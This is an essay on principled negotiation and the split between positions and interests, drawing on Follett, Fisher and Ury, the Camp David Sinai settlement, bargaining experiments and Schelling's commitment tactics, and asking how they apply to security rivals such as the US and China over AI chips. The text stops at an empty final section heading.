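# Positions and underlying interests in negotiations between security rivals

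## Positions, interests and the method of Getting to Yes

Principled negotiation is a method of bargaining that Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, and William Ury, an anthropologist, set out in their 1981 book *Getting to Yes*. They advise negotiators to focus on the needs and fears behind each side's demands, because a deal can often meet both sides' needs when no deal could meet both sides' demands. Bruce Patton became a co-author with the second edition in 1991. Many law and business schools teach the method. The book has sold some eight million copies in thirty-six languages, according to *In Memoriam*, a tribute to Fisher by Bordone and colleagues (2013).

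Fisher intended the method for wars as well as for disputes over wages and house prices. He served in the Second World War, lost his college roommate and two close friends in it, and later advised governments and rebels, including both sides in El Salvador's civil war. Bordone, who taught with him, suspects that most of these efforts did not succeed. The method's popularity in classrooms is therefore weak evidence of how well it suits security rivals, states that each see the other as a possible military threat.

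### The library window

The distinction between a demand and the reason for it is older than *Getting to Yes*. In *Constructive Conflict*, the American management thinker Mary Parker Follett (1925) described a disagreement in a small room in the Harvard library, where someone else wanted the window open and she wanted it shut. They opened a window in the next room, where nobody was sitting. Follett argued that neither of them gave anything up, because the other person only wanted more air in the room and she only wanted to keep the north wind off herself.

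Fisher and Ury retell Follett's story as a quarrel between two men over how far to open a window. A librarian asks each man why, then opens a window in the next room. Fisher and Ury credit Follett only in a line of their acknowledgements. *To Mary Parker Follett*, a Wolters Kluwer blog post by an admirer of hers, quotes that line.

A *position* is the outcome or demand that a party states, such as "open" or "shut" in the library, or "full withdrawal" or "no chip controls" between governments. *Focusing On Interests*, the US Department of Veterans Affairs' guidance on settling disputes, describes positions as "statements or demands framed as solutions". A party that states a position has already chosen a solution, and the other side hears it without hearing the problem it is meant to solve. An *interest* is the need, aim or fear that the party wants its position to serve. In the library, the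 interests were fresh air and shelter from a draught.

Fisher and Ury define interests broadly, with basic human needs at the centre. *Cooperative or Interest-Based Negotiation*, a law-school textbook chapter by Folberg, Golann and colleagues (2010), lists these needs as security, economic well-being, a sense of belonging, recognition, and control over one's life. Fears also count as interests. A government that refuses to pull its troops back may be afraid of a surprise attack, and one that walks out over the seating plan may want the other side to treat it as an equal. The broad definition lets negotiators take seriously motives that a table of demands leaves out, but it doesn't rule out an interest such as "to be stronger than you".

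Follett thought a dispute could end in three ways. In domination, one side wins. In compromise, each side gives up part of what it wants, as the two library users would have done by leaving the window half open. In integration, the parties find an arrangement that satisfies both sides' desires. She distrusted compromise because she thought a party that had given up part of its desire would sooner or later try for the rest, and she told her audience to watch industrial and international disputes for proof. She gave examples but did not count how often this happened, and many compromises do last. Her prediction is most plausible where the losing side's need remains unmet and its strength is growing.

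### The four rules

Fisher and Ury organise their advice under four headings, which the Harvard Program on Negotiation's *Principled Negotiation* explains with everyday cases:

1. Separate the people from the problem. Negotiators deal with anger, mistrust and misunderstanding directly, by listening and by checking what the other side meant. They do not try to buy goodwill with concessions on the substance.
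2. Focus on interests, not positions. Each side asks why the other wants what it demands. It asks in order to understand, and not to make the other side justify itself.
3. Invent options for mutual gain. The parties think up many possible deals before they commit to one, and hold back criticism while they do it. An option can change the timing, add a condition, or trade a concession on one issue for a concession on another.
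4. Insist on using objective criteria. Where the parties' interests do clash, they look for a standard that neither of them controls, such as a market price, an expert's opinion or a legal rule. An insurer and the owner of a wrecked car can agree to settle at the figure in a published price guide.

The method depends mostly on the second rule, and Fisher and Ury give two reasons why it should work. The first is that several positions can usually satisfy one interest. People tend to adopt the most obvious position and stop there, as the library users did with the nearest window, so looking at the alternatives may turn up one that the other side can accept.

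Their other reason is that opposed positions often hide interests that are shared or at least compatible. Compatible interests are different but can both be met. Folberg and colleagues retell a story often used to teach negotiation, in which two sisters fight over the last orange until they learn that one wants the juice and the other wants the rind for a cake. Shared interests are the same on both sides. For example, a landlord and a tenant may argue over the rent while both want a long and quiet tenancy.

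Both claims describe what is usual, and the word "often" is an important qualification in the second. If both sisters want the juice of the orange, their interests conflict just as their positions do.

### Reservation points and the room for a deal

Fisher and Ury tell negotiators to work out their *best alternative to a negotiated agreement*, or BATNA, rather than accept any deal they can get. A party's BATNA is the best course open to it if the talks fail. For a plaintiff it may be a trial, for a house-hunter another house, and for a government sanctions, an arms build-up or war. The BATNA sets the party's *reservation point*, the worst deal it would still accept. The deals both parties would accept make up the *zone of possible agreement*.

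Suppose a dealer has promised the seller of a used car $8,000, so she will accept nothing less from a private buyer. The buyer can get an equally good car elsewhere for $10,000, so he will pay nothing more. The zone of possible agreement runs from $8,000 to $10,000, and any price inside it leaves both better off than no deal. At $9,000, each gains $1,000. If the dealer had promised $10,500, the zone would be empty, and both should walk away. Listening to each other would not change that unless it led them to change the terms.

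Haggling over the price inside the zone is *distributive bargaining*, in which whatever one side gains, the other loses. *Integrative bargaining* makes both sides better off by trading on what each values most. Suppose the seller needs the car for three more weeks and would otherwise pay $400 for a rental, while waiting would cost the buyer only $100 worth of trouble. If he agrees to wait, she can accept as little as $7,600 and he can pay up to $9,900. The zone widens from $2,000 to $2,300, and the extra $300 is the difference between what the three weeks are worth to her and to him. Rowe (2004), in notes for a negotiation course at MIT, finds the same principle in happy marriages, where the partner who cares less about a matter gives way.

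Negotiators can also create value when their forecasts differ. Folberg and colleagues reprint a case from the negotiation scholars David Lax and James Sebenius in which a singer and a concert hall owner could not agree on a fee. The singer expected a full house, and the owner expected to fill half of it. They settled on a modest fixed fee plus a share of the ticket receipts, which each thought a good deal given his own forecast, though such a contract depends on an honest ticket count.

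A stated position is a poor guide to the reservation point. Follett recalled a wage dispute in Massachusetts in which the lowest-paid women earned $8 or $9 a week and two of their representatives demanded a minimum of $22.40. Nobody could expect such a large rise all at once, and the employers still did not know what the women really thought they should have.

After widening the zone, the parties must still choose a point in it. The seller and the buyer have $300 more to share, but they can quarrel over all $2,300. This was the main objection of James White, a law professor who reviewed *Getting to Yes* in 1984. He granted that too many negotiators miss chances for joint gain, but he argued that nearly every negotiation eventually reaches a stage where "one for me is minus one for you". In his view this stage is the most demanding, and Fisher and Ury wrote as though a clever negotiator could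 avoid it. He also criticized the fourth rule, arguing that in a large personal-injury suit a good lawyer can find a respectable-looking standard for almost any figure.

Fisher replied that two parties who want opposite things still share an interest in settling the matter quickly and amicably, so they can treat the choice of procedure as a joint problem. White is right on the narrow point that even an excellent procedure gives the last dollar to one side. Fisher's reply is convincing when both sides will accept whatever result the procedure gives, as they easily can with a price guide for used cars. Governments have more trouble finding such a guide. In the nuclear arms talks of the early 1970s, the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles and the United States had more warheads, so the choice of what to count largely determined who was ahead.

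### What changes when the parties are rival states

The car sale example rests on two assumptions. The first is that if the buyer's cheque bounces, the seller can sue him and a court can seize his property. The second is that once the sale is over, she has no reason to care how much he gained, because he will not use the $1,000 against her.

Security rivals cannot count on a court to enforce their agreements. The International Court of Justice hears a dispute between states only if they have consented to its jurisdiction, and the UN Security Council, which can act to enforce the court's judgments, gives five states a veto, including the United States and China. A deal between those two lasts as long as both find it worth keeping. Money, technology or time that one government gains from a deal can also become weapons or leverage later, so each has to consider how much the other is getting.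 Scholars of international relations call this a concern with relative gains.

Fisher's work in El Salvador suggests that neither difference makes the method useless. The government there would not discuss reform of the courts, elections or land ownership until the rebels laid down their arms. The rebels would not discuss a ceasefire until the government reformed the courts and elections and committed itself to redistributing land. Danny Ertel, who advised both sides alongside Fisher, recalls in the Harvard tribute that he and Fisher wrote a single memo for both leaderships. One chart showed that if the rebels said yes, they would have put down their guns with nothing to show for twelve years of war. Another showed that if President Cristiani said yes, he would seem to have given in to violence and might face a military coup. The memo ended by proposing parallel talks on security, politics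 and civil society, without preconditions.

The rebel commanders read the president's chart, saw his difficulty and read on to the proposal with interest. The president's side received the identical memo, which opened with the rebels' reasons for refusing him, and read no further. Fisher and Ertel then found it harder to get permission to enter the country. They recovered, and formal talks under a UN mediator eventually ended the war, though Ertel, who tells the story as a participant, claims only a background role for their work. Two details of his account apply to rivals in general. The opposing positions came largely from a fear of going first, which neither side stated in its demands. And because no court could police a ceasefire, Fisher pressed the two sides to agree to investigate breaches jointly, so that a single extremist with a gun could not end the peace.

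The warring sides in El Salvador had to share a country afterwards and could hope to become rival parties in one political system, a prospect that two great powers don't have. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*), but in November they still disagreed over AI chips and export controls (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

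Whether principled negotiation can help security rivals depends on three questions. The first is when the method works between rivals, as it did in Fisher and Ury's leading case, the settlement that returned the Sinai to Egypt and gave Israel the security it wanted there. The second is how much of the method remains useful when interests clash because each government aims to be stronger than the other. The third is which disputes between Washington and Beijing over AI resemble the library window, where both sides could get what they wanted, and which resemble the last $2,300 of the car sale, where one side's gain was the other's loss.

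## How trading on interests settled the Sinai dispute

Israel captured the Sinai peninsula from Egypt in June 1967 and returned it under a peace treaty the two countries signed in March 1979. The Sinai is a desert of about 60,000 square kilometres between the Suez Canal and Israel's southern border, nearly three times the size of Israel. Most of the hard bargaining took place in September 1978 at Camp David, the American president's country retreat. Jimmy Carter spent thirteen days there mediating between President Anwar Sadat of Egypt and Prime Minister Menachem Begin of Israel.

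### The maps and the reasons for them

In Fisher and Ury's account, Egypt demanded all of the Sinai, up to the old border, and Israel insisted on keeping some of it. People repeatedly drew maps with the border in different places, but none was acceptable to both countries.

Fisher and Ury then ask what each government wanted the land for. Egypt wanted sovereignty. Foreign powers had ruled the country for most of the previous two thousand years, and the last British troops had left the canal only in 1956, so no Egyptian president could easily give up part of the country. Israel wanted safety from a surprise attack. Reservists make up most of its wartime army, and calling them up takes time. Egyptian tanks at the border could attack immediately, but tanks near the canal would first have to cross about 200 kilometres of desert.

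An agreement could restore Egypt's sovereignty over all of the Sinai and still give Israel warning time before an attack by keeping Egyptian tanks far from Israel.

Egypt and Israel were closer to agreement on the Sinai in 1978 than the story of the maps suggests. In December 1977, a month after Sadat addressed Israel's parliament in Jerusalem, Begin offered to recognise Egyptian sovereignty over the whole peninsula if Israeli settlements and airfields could stay there under Israeli protection. So Israel had begun to separate ownership from security well before the Camp David summit of September 1978. On 7 September, during the summit, the Israeli foreign minister, Moshe Dayan, and defence minister, Ezer Weizman, explained their country's security needs in the Sinai to the Americans, according to the Center for Israel Education. The remaining disagreements over the Sinai were mainly about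 the settlements, the airfields and the limits on Egyptian forces.

### What each side got

The United Nations' text of the *Egypt-Israel peace treaty* (1979) divides the peninsula, and a strip of Israel beside it, into four zones:

| Zone | Where it lies | What it may contain |
|---|---|---|
| A | Western Sinai, beside the canal | One Egyptian division: up to 22,000 troops, 230 tanks and 126 artillery pieces |
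| B | Central Sinai | Four Egyptian border battalions: up to 4,000 troops with light weapons and wheeled vehicles |
| C | Eastern Sinai, beside Israel and the Gulf of Aqaba | A UN force and Egyptian civil police |
| D | The Israeli side of the border | Four Israeli infantry battalions: up to 4,000 troops, with no tanks or artillery |

Combat aircraft could fly only over Zones A and D. Egypt could put early-warning stations only in Zone A, and Israel only in Zone D. UN teams would check the limits at least twice a month, and within 48 hours if either government asked. The UN force could be removed only if both governments agreed or the Security Council voted for it with all five permanent members in favour. Israelis had a particular reason to want this clause, because in May 1967 Egypt had told UN peacekeepers to leave the Sinai, they had left, and war followed within three weeks.

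Israel withdrew in stages. It had nine months to pull back to a line from El-Arish on the Mediterranean to the southern tip of the peninsula, and three years to leave altogether. The two countries would exchange ambassadors after the first stage, so Egypt had to begin normal relations while Israel still held the eastern Sinai. Until the final withdrawal, Israel could also keep surveillance posts with up to 700 staff in the buffer zone. Egypt opened the Suez Canal to Israeli ships. Treaty disputes that the two governments couldn't settle by talking would go to conciliation or arbitration. They used that clause for Taba, a small stretch of beach on the Gulf of Aqaba, and Israel handed it over in 1989 after the arbitrators ruled for Egypt.

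The United States paid for much of what Israel gave up. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, reported in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Brown to President Carter* that Israel's two Sinai airbases, Eitam and Etzion, held up to four squadrons, or 120 planes. Carter had said at Camp David that the United States would help move the bases to the Negev, the desert inside Israel, if Congress approved the money.

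A later *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Brown to President Carter* put the aid at $1.5 billion for Egypt and $2.0 to $2.5 billion for Israel over three years, on top of the $1.785 billion Israel already received each year. Carter (1979), in *Letter to Six Congressional Committee Chairmen on the Egyptian-Israeli Peace Treaty*, asked for a larger total of $4.8 billion in special aid to the two countries over three years, in addition to the regular programmes.

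### One draft, many revisions

At Camp David the Americans did most of the writing. Sadat and Begin quarrelled so badly in their first meetings that Carter stopped bringing them together to negotiate, and his team carried drafts between the two delegations instead. Fisher was an advocate of this procedure, in which a third party writes one text and the competing sides revise it, as Bordone and his co-authors recall in their tribute. It has five steps:

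1. The mediator asks each side what it needs and why, without asking it to propose terms or give anything up.
2. The mediator writes a rough draft that binds nobody.
3. Each side says what is wrong with the draft. The mediator does not ask whether it accepts.
4. The mediator rewrites the draft to meet the criticisms, shows it to both sides again, and repeats this until further changes no longer improve it.
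5. The mediator gives both sides the finished text and asks each for a yes or a no.

By Fisher and Ury's count the Americans went through some 23 drafts in the thirteen days.

When the procedure works, it works because negotiators give up less by criticizing a draft than by making a concession. If Begin had offered Sadat the airfields, Sadat could have accepted and asked for more. If Begin instead told Carter that a draft was useless because it left 120 planes without a base, he gave nothing away, and Carter learned that bases in the Negev might solve the problem. The last step also helps because each leader makes a single decision about the whole package, knowing that his yes will count only if the other says yes too. He doesn't have to make a series of concessions while wondering whether the other side will match them.

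The settlements needed a different solution because Begin had promised never to remove them and would not break that promise himself. He agreed to put the question to Israel's parliament, which approved the Camp David agreements on 27 September by 84 votes to 19.

A single text doesn't make the mediator neutral, though. The Americans decided what went into each draft, and they could press the two leaders in ways an ordinary mediator can't. When Sadat packed his bags near the end of the summit, Carter went to his cabin and warned him that leaving would damage Egypt's relations with the United States, and Sadat stayed. Bordone credits Fisher's advice with helping to bring about the Camp David agreements. The procedure probably did help, but its effect is hard to separate from Carter's influence.

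### What the textbook version leaves out

Unlike the two people in the Harvard library, who both gave up their demands about the nearest window, Sadat gave up nothing on territory. He demanded the whole Sinai and got it, free of Israeli troops, settlers and airfields, so Israel made nearly all the concessions on the land itself.

The settlement was still a trade, because Egypt made concessions on other issues. It recognised Israel, agreed to let Israel bid for Egyptian oil on the same terms as other buyers, and accepted foreign inspection of its army on its own soil. But a negotiator who concluded from the Sinai case that a stated demand usually hides something more flexible would have misjudged Sadat, who wanted sovereignty over the land and said so. This is one of several reasons critics doubt that positions and interests can always be separated.

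The two countries' interests don't explain the timing of the settlement either, because those interests had not changed since 1971, when Egypt already wanted sovereignty over the Sinai and Israel wanted warning time before an attack. That February, Sadat told Gunnar Jarring, the UN's mediator, that Egypt was ready for a peace agreement if Israel withdrew, and Israel replied that it would not return to the lines it held before the 1967 war. In October 1973, Egypt's army crossed the Suez Canal by surprise, and more than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war that followed.

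The 1973 war made having no deal look worse to both governments. Egypt had surprised Israel even though Israel held the whole peninsula. Sadat had chosen when to attack, yet Israeli troops ended the war on his side of the canal. Both reservation points moved, and Israel became willing to discuss terms it had refused in 1971. The comparison isn't perfect, because Sadat's 1971 terms also covered Gaza and the Palestinian refugees, and historians disagree about whether a deal was possible then. Even so, the two sides in 1971 probably lacked more than an understanding of each other's interests.

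American aid also mattered. An American participant whose recollections appear in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* had no doubt that aid to both countries was "a major inducement in the Camp David process". He sat in on few of the detailed talks, and we can't know what would have happened without the aid. Still, the special aid came to $1.6 billion a year across the two countries, nearly as much as Israel's entire regular aid. Washington had its own reasons for paying, including keeping Egypt out of the Soviet camp, which Sadat had been leaving since 1972. The role of aid limits how far the case applies to two great powers, since no richer country exists to pay them both to agree.

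The leaders also set aside the hardest question, the future of the West Bank and Gaza. Sadat wanted progress for the Palestinians there, but Begin's government had not agreed to negotiate on the basis of Palestinian self-determination. At Camp David they signed one framework for the Sinai and another for Palestinian self-government. To Carter's great frustration, the self-government plan did not truly begin to operate until after the Oslo Accords of 1993, according to the Center for Israel Education.

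Egypt and Israel disagreed over whether the two Camp David frameworks depended on each other, and the treaty's drafters handled this with ambiguous wording. Article VI required each country to honour the treaty whatever any other party did, so Israel could argue that Egypt owed it peace even if the Palestinian talks failed. The two governments also signed a minute stating that Article VI must not contradict the Camp David framework for those talks, which suited Egypt, but the next sentence states that this must not contravene Article VI. The passage met neither government's interest, but each could read it in its own favour and sign. Other Arab governments thought Israel's reading would hold in practice, and the Arab League suspended Egypt within days of the signing.

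The inspections also needed an outside sponsor. Egypt and Israel had planned on a UN force, but the Soviet Union opposed the treaty and the Security Council never provided one, so the United States organised a separate multinational force, which began work in 1982. Fisher and Ury's method explains the terms of the bargain very well, because someone had to see that who owned the Sinai and where tanks could be stationed were different questions. It does much less to explain why both governments were willing to accept those terms in 1979.

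### How differences create gains

Lax and Sebenius (1986) set out the general principle in *Interests*, where they judge any proposal by how well it serves a party's interests. In *The Manager as Negotiator*, published the same year, they list three differences that negotiators can trade on: in priorities, in forecasts and in attitudes to risk.

Priorities are the easiest to put into numbers. Suppose Egypt and Israel each divide 100 points between two issues, the land and the tanks, according to how much each issue matters to them. These numbers are invented for illustration:

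| Outcome | Points for Egypt | Points for Israel |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt gets all the land | 80 | 0 |
| They divide the land equally | 40 | 15 |
| Israel keeps all the land | 0 | 30 |
| Egyptian tanks may go up to the border | 20 | 0 |
| Egyptian tanks may go halfway | 10 | 35 |
| Egyptian tanks stay near the canal | 0 | 70 |

If the two governments compromise on both issues, Egypt gets 40 + 10 = 50 points and Israel gets 15 + 35 = 50. If Egypt takes all the land and keeps its tanks near the canal, Egypt gets 80 and Israel gets 70. Both do better than under the compromise because each wins outright on the issue it cares about more.

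As in the car sale, the gain comes entirely from the difference in priorities. If both governments instead put 60 points on the land and 40 on the tanks, the same trade would give Egypt 60 and Israel 40, and Israel would prefer the 50 it could get from compromising. The two scores would add up to 100 under any package, so the bargaining would be purely distributive even though it covers two issues.

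The first table probably overstates the compromise's value to Egypt, since half of the Sinai would have been worth far less than 40 points to a president who could not be seen to surrender any of it. The table also leaves out any concern a government might have about the other's score. The trade improves on the compromise by 30 points for Egypt and 20 for Israel, and a government that objected to the difference in gains might refuse it.

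Negotiators rarely know each other's priorities, and rivals have reasons not to reveal them. Bazerman (2003), in *The Mythical Fixed Pie*, an article for negotiators by a Harvard Business School professor, suggests making several different offers at once, all equally good for the side that makes them. In the invented example, Egypt could offer a choice between two packages:

- Egypt takes all the land and keeps its tanks near the canal.
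- Egypt takes three-quarters of the land and puts its tanks wherever it likes.

Egypt could make two offers, each worth 80 points to itself. The first is worth 70 points to Israel and the second only 7.5, so Israel would reject the second far more firmly, and Egypt would learn that the tanks mattered more to Israel than the land. A negotiator can learn from this technique even when the other side rejects every offer, although a careful opponent can fake its reactions.

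Egypt and Israel could also trade on their different forecasts. Israel feared that Egypt would attack again, while Sadat presumably trusted his own intentions. Suppose a safeguard would take 100 points from Egypt if Egypt attacked and nothing otherwise, and would be worth 100 points to Israel in an attack. If Egypt puts the chance of its attacking at 2% and Israel puts it at 20%, Egypt expects to lose 2 points on average and Israel expects to gain 20. By their own estimates, both would be better off if Egypt accepted the safeguard in return for an Israeli concession worth between 2 and 20 points. The treaty's staged withdrawal and regular inspections fit this pattern. They were a small burden to Egypt if it meant to keep the peace, and they protected Israel if it didn't.

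Parties who differ in how much risk they can bear can trade on that difference, as in insurance, where someone who can't afford a loss pays someone who can. In giving up the Sinai, Israel also gave up the oil wells it had been using there. It gained the right to bid for Egyptian oil on the same terms as other buyers, but this was not much protection for a small country that many oil producers refused to supply. The United States separately guaranteed Israel's oil supply. This made sense because a cut-off would have been a disaster for Israel, while covering it would have been a modest expense for the United States.

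### What negotiators miss in experiments

Psychologists have studied how often people overlook gains of this kind. In a typical experiment, two people play opposite sides of a job offer or a sale. Each gets a private sheet showing how many points each outcome is worth to them, and they negotiate until they reach a deal. Since the researchers wrote both sheets, they know what the pair could have achieved.

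In an exercise Bazerman describes, Leigh Thompson, a psychologist at Northwestern University, had pairs negotiate eight issues. Both sides wanted the same outcome on two of them, yet 39% of the pairs failed to agree on that outcome for at least one of the two. Many of the negotiators who did agree on it thought they had beaten the other side on that issue.

*Social perception in negotiation* (Thompson and Hastie, 1990) reports two studies of what negotiators believed about each other's interests. Most of them began by expecting the other side's interests to be completely opposed to their own. The paper distinguishes two errors. In a fixed-sum error, a negotiator assumes that the other side's gains always equal her own losses, and so misses chances to trade. An Egyptian official would make this error by assuming that Israel cared about the land as much as Egypt did. In an incompatibility error,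 a negotiator assumes that the two sides disagree on an issue where they want the same thing. The two errors appeared to be unrelated, so a negotiator who learns to look for trades may still miss something that both sides already want.

Negotiators did most of their learning in the first few minutes of talking, and those who learned early earned more. In another paper, Thompson and Hastie (1990) examined what negotiators said while thinking aloud. They identified six ways in which negotiators with mistaken beliefs differed from more accurate ones after five minutes, and concluded that a beginner's errors need not matter if she corrects them early. Quick learners may simply be better negotiators, so their higher earnings don't prove that teaching people to ask about interests would raise everyone's score. It also isn't obvious how a lesson about the first five minutes applies to governments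 that have studied each other for years and whose leaders may barely speak to each other.

Thompson and Hrebec (1996), in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, pooled the results of 32 experiments and found that "lose-lose" agreements, which leave both sides worse off than another agreement they could easily have reached, were pervasive. People sometimes settled for one even when they knew that their interests were compatible, so better information doesn't always solve the problem.

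These experiments measure how often negotiators miss a shared interest, but not how often one exists, because the experimenters write it into both sides' sheets. Thompson's 39% is the rate of missing shared interests in talks that were certain to contain them. If half of all disputes between rival states contained a hidden shared interest and the negotiators missed it at the same rate, they would miss one in about 20% of disputes. If only one dispute in twenty contained one, the figure would be about 2%.

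Bazerman holds that only a small percentage of negotiations are purely distributive, and Pietroni (2008) states that most negotiations allow agreements that satisfy all the parties' needs. Neither counts actual negotiations to support the claim. These claims may well be true of business, where the parties usually have price, timing, quality and future orders to trade, but that would not show that they are true of disputes between armed rivals.

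Bazerman gives a Cold War example of the fixed-sum assumption. Floyd Spence, an American congressman, reasoned about the SALT talks on nuclear weapons that the Russians would sign only a treaty in their interest, and that such a treaty therefore couldn't be in America's. Bazerman calls this overly simplistic, and as a general rule it is, since both countries wanted to avoid a nuclear war. In an experiment, the researcher could show Spence his mistake by comparing the two sides' sheets, but there were no such sheets for the United States and the Soviet Union. Whether Spence was wrong about a particular treaty depended on what the Soviet leaders wanted, and in particular on whether they wanted to be safe or to be ahead.

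## Why negotiators hold to positions and hide interests

In the SALT talks, American and Soviet officials each had reasons to misrepresent what they wanted, and each side knew the other did too. Fisher and Ury treat bargaining over positions largely as a bad habit that people can unlearn. Some of it is, but scholars of bargaining have shown that a government can have good reasons to hold to its position even when it understands its rival well. Some critics also doubt that anyone can cleanly separate positions from interests.

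### The ladder of reasons

Provis (1996), in *Interests vs positions*, argued that attending to interests and ignoring positions can sometimes do harm. One difficulty is that both words are ambiguous. Take the American restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. An official who has to keep explaining the reason for them might climb a ladder like this one, which starts at the bottom:

- Top: the United States must be safe from attack and coercion.
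- Middle: the United States must stay ahead of China in AI.
- Bottom: American companies must not sell advanced AI chips to China.

The lead in AI is an interest that the chip controls serve. But it is also a position, because it is one way to be safe and there might be others, such as better defences or an arms agreement.

Whether a dispute looks solvable can depend on how broadly each side's interests are described. Beijing wants the chips, so the two governments clash over that specific demand. They also clash if the interest is described as being ahead, since they can't both be. If it is described as security, they may be able to agree, because two countries can sometimes both be safe. Fisher and Ury tell negotiators to ask why the other side wants something, but not when to stop asking. Broader answers are also vaguer. Almost any policy can be defended as a matter of security, so a rival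 who hears only that word doesn't learn what to offer.

One practical test is to ask whether a party would accept a substitute. An official who would give up the lead in exchange for reliable protection holds it as a position, while for one who would refuse every such exchange, the lead is an interest in itself. Sadat treated sovereignty over the Sinai as an interest in itself. The test depends on accurate answers, and officials may not know in advance what they would accept.

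### What positions are good for

Provis also noted that positions play a part in communication and in bargaining between groups. A position gives the other side something definite to accept or refuse. Observers can check a "full withdrawal" against a map, but they cannot check in the same way whether a country has received respect.

A position can also hold a group together. Workers who want a raise for different reasons can all support a demand for $2 an hour more. Cutcher-Gershenfeld (1994), in *Bargaining Over How to Bargain in Labor-Management Negotiations*, drew on dozens of training courses he had taken or taught. In the traditional style, only the chief negotiator speaks for the team. Trainers in interest-based bargaining discourage this because it blocks the flow of ideas, but he noticed that it helps leaders manage splits on their own side. He thought negotiators used extreme opening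 demands and slow concessions largely for the benefit of people outside the room. These tactics help negotiators find out what their members expect and later persuade them that nobody could have won a better deal.

Provis also argues that some negotiations are partly about values and perceptions. Two governments may disagree about whether a laboratory makes weapons, or about whether anyone should recognise a regime that seized power by force. Fisher and Ury can partly answer this. Their first rule covers misperceptions, and rivals who disagree about facts can agree on inspections, as Egypt and Israel did. Their answer on values is weaker. They can count recognition and belonging as interests, but the more motives they count as interests, the less reason they have to expect interests to be easier to reconcile than demands.

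Real negotiations also mix the two styles. In *Problems with the System of Negotiation Models, Part 1*, a post on the blog Indisputably, a scholar who asked lawyers to describe their latest settlements reports that some fitted the positional or the interest-based model neatly and others did not. Lawsuits differ greatly from arms talks, but this supports Provis's modest claim that negotiators need to pay attention to both positions and interests.

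### White, Fisher and the price of candour

In his 1984 review of *Getting to Yes*, James White argued that a negotiator's role is "at least passively to mislead his opponent about his settling point" (reprinted in Folberg and colleagues). He also complained that Fisher and Ury neglect distributive bargaining and say nothing about first offers or the pace of concessions, which he said affect the result.

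In a reply printed alongside the review in the *Journal of Legal Education*, Fisher wrote that White was more concerned with how the world is, while he himself was more concerned with "what intelligent people ought to do". He wanted students to learn about bluffing because they would certainly meet it, but he also wanted them to negotiate better than their parents had. He rejected White's idea of "raw power" and thought a negotiator's influence comes from a combination of things, including skill, a good relationship, a legitimate claim, a well-designed proposal and a strong alternative to the deal.

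Fisher was right that common practice isn't a good guide to best practice, since people who bluff miss deals. White was also right that good advice depends on what the other side will do with a candid answer. His charge of naivety goes a little too far, because Fisher and Ury do not ask negotiators to disclose everything, but they say too little about what to hide.

The car sale, with its limits of $8,000 for the seller and $10,000 for the buyer, shows why a negotiator would hide a reservation point. Suppose that each names a limit once, and that they settle halfway between the two limits if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's. Each can tell the truth or bluff by $1,500:

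| | Seller admits $8,000 | Seller claims $9,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer admits $10,000 | Price $9,000; each gains $1,000 | Price $9,750; buyer gains $250, seller gains $1,750 |
| Buyer claims $8,500 | Price $8,250; buyer gains $1,750, seller gains $250 | No deal; neither gains |

A buyer who reveals his true limit to a bluffing seller gains $250, where he would have gained $1,000 if she had been honest too. If he expects her to be honest, he does better by bluffing. On average, he gains more by bluffing if he thinks the chance that she is bluffing is below 75%, and the same is true for her. If each bluffs three times in four, neither can do better by bluffing more or less often, and they lose a deal worth $2,000 about 56% of the time. Real buyers and sellers can talk again after a failed offer, so they would lose fewer deals, but reaching agreement would take longer.

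In a 1996 article that Folberg and colleagues excerpt, the law professor Gerald Wetlaufer concluded that negotiators should be more willing to reveal which issues matter most to them than to reveal their reservation points, the worst terms they would accept. Revealing priorities may make a trade possible, while revealing a reservation point brings no comparable gain. This is sensible advice, but Lax and Sebenius show that even priorities are risky to reveal. A negotiator who offers to accept one term in return for a favour on another may find that the other side takes the concession and then bargains afresh over the favour. A husband who would happily give his wife custody of their child may "suddenly" want custody himself, to get better terms on alimony.

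Negotiators who speak frankly about their interests can be exploited even when the person across the table is honest. Cutcher-Gershenfeld knew of three cases in which management's negotiators sincerely adopted interest-based bargaining and worked out balanced trades with a union. Each time, senior managers stepped in at the last minute, kept the terms that favoured the company and rejected those that favoured the workers. The union leaders blamed interest-based bargaining as well as the managers. Three cases don't show how common this is, but a diplomat who speaks frankly to an honest counterpart faces the same danger from that counterpart's superiors.

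### Tying one's own hands

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) explained how a negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to concede. He imagined a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 but who wants to pay only $16,000. The seller won't believe him if he just says that $16,000 is his limit, so he makes a binding bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. Any price above $16,000 would then cost him more than $21,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him. If the seller sees the bet and has no better offer, she does best to accept $16,000.

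Schelling called this a commitment. The buyer in the example has changed his own reservation point, so it now matches his position. A commitment in this sense differs from the commitment problem, in which a party can't credibly promise to keep a deal if power or circumstances later change.

Governments can't place such bets, but Schelling described some substitutes:

- Diplomats can make public statements that stir up opinion at home until it permits no concession.
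- A president can negotiate under a law that Congress will not be back in session to change in time.
- A government can attach its demand to a principle, such as never recognising regimes imposed by force, so that giving way would discredit the principle too.

These tactics give a government a reason to resist Fisher and Ury's advice to invent options. Schelling observed that adding new subjects to a negotiation gives the committed side a way out, which weakens its commitment. A government that explains why it wants something invites its rival to suggest other ways of getting it. Secrecy also weakens commitments, because people at home can't punish a retreat they don't know about.

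The danger is that both sides commit themselves to incompatible demands. Schelling imagined two people bargaining by post, each of whom signs a binding final offer before the other's letter arrives. The offers conflict, and neither person can change theirs. When one side does decide to give way, Schelling advised the other to help it reinterpret its original demand to fit the concession. Even a hard bargainer may therefore need some of the ingenuity that Fisher and Ury recommend.

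It is hard to say how often governments use the tactic deliberately. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that he had the idea as a graduate student and then saw it confirmed continually during five years of work on foreign-aid and military negotiations. He was already looking for it, and he admitted in the essay that an observer can seldom tell a deliberate commitment from an instinctive or accidental one. *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006) traces his work to microeconomics and a parochial American view of the Cold War, and argues that he misrepresented the bargaining over Cuba and Vietnam, two of his main illustrations. The logic of the house example still holds, but his cases are weak evidence that governments bargain this way.

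### The negotiation at home

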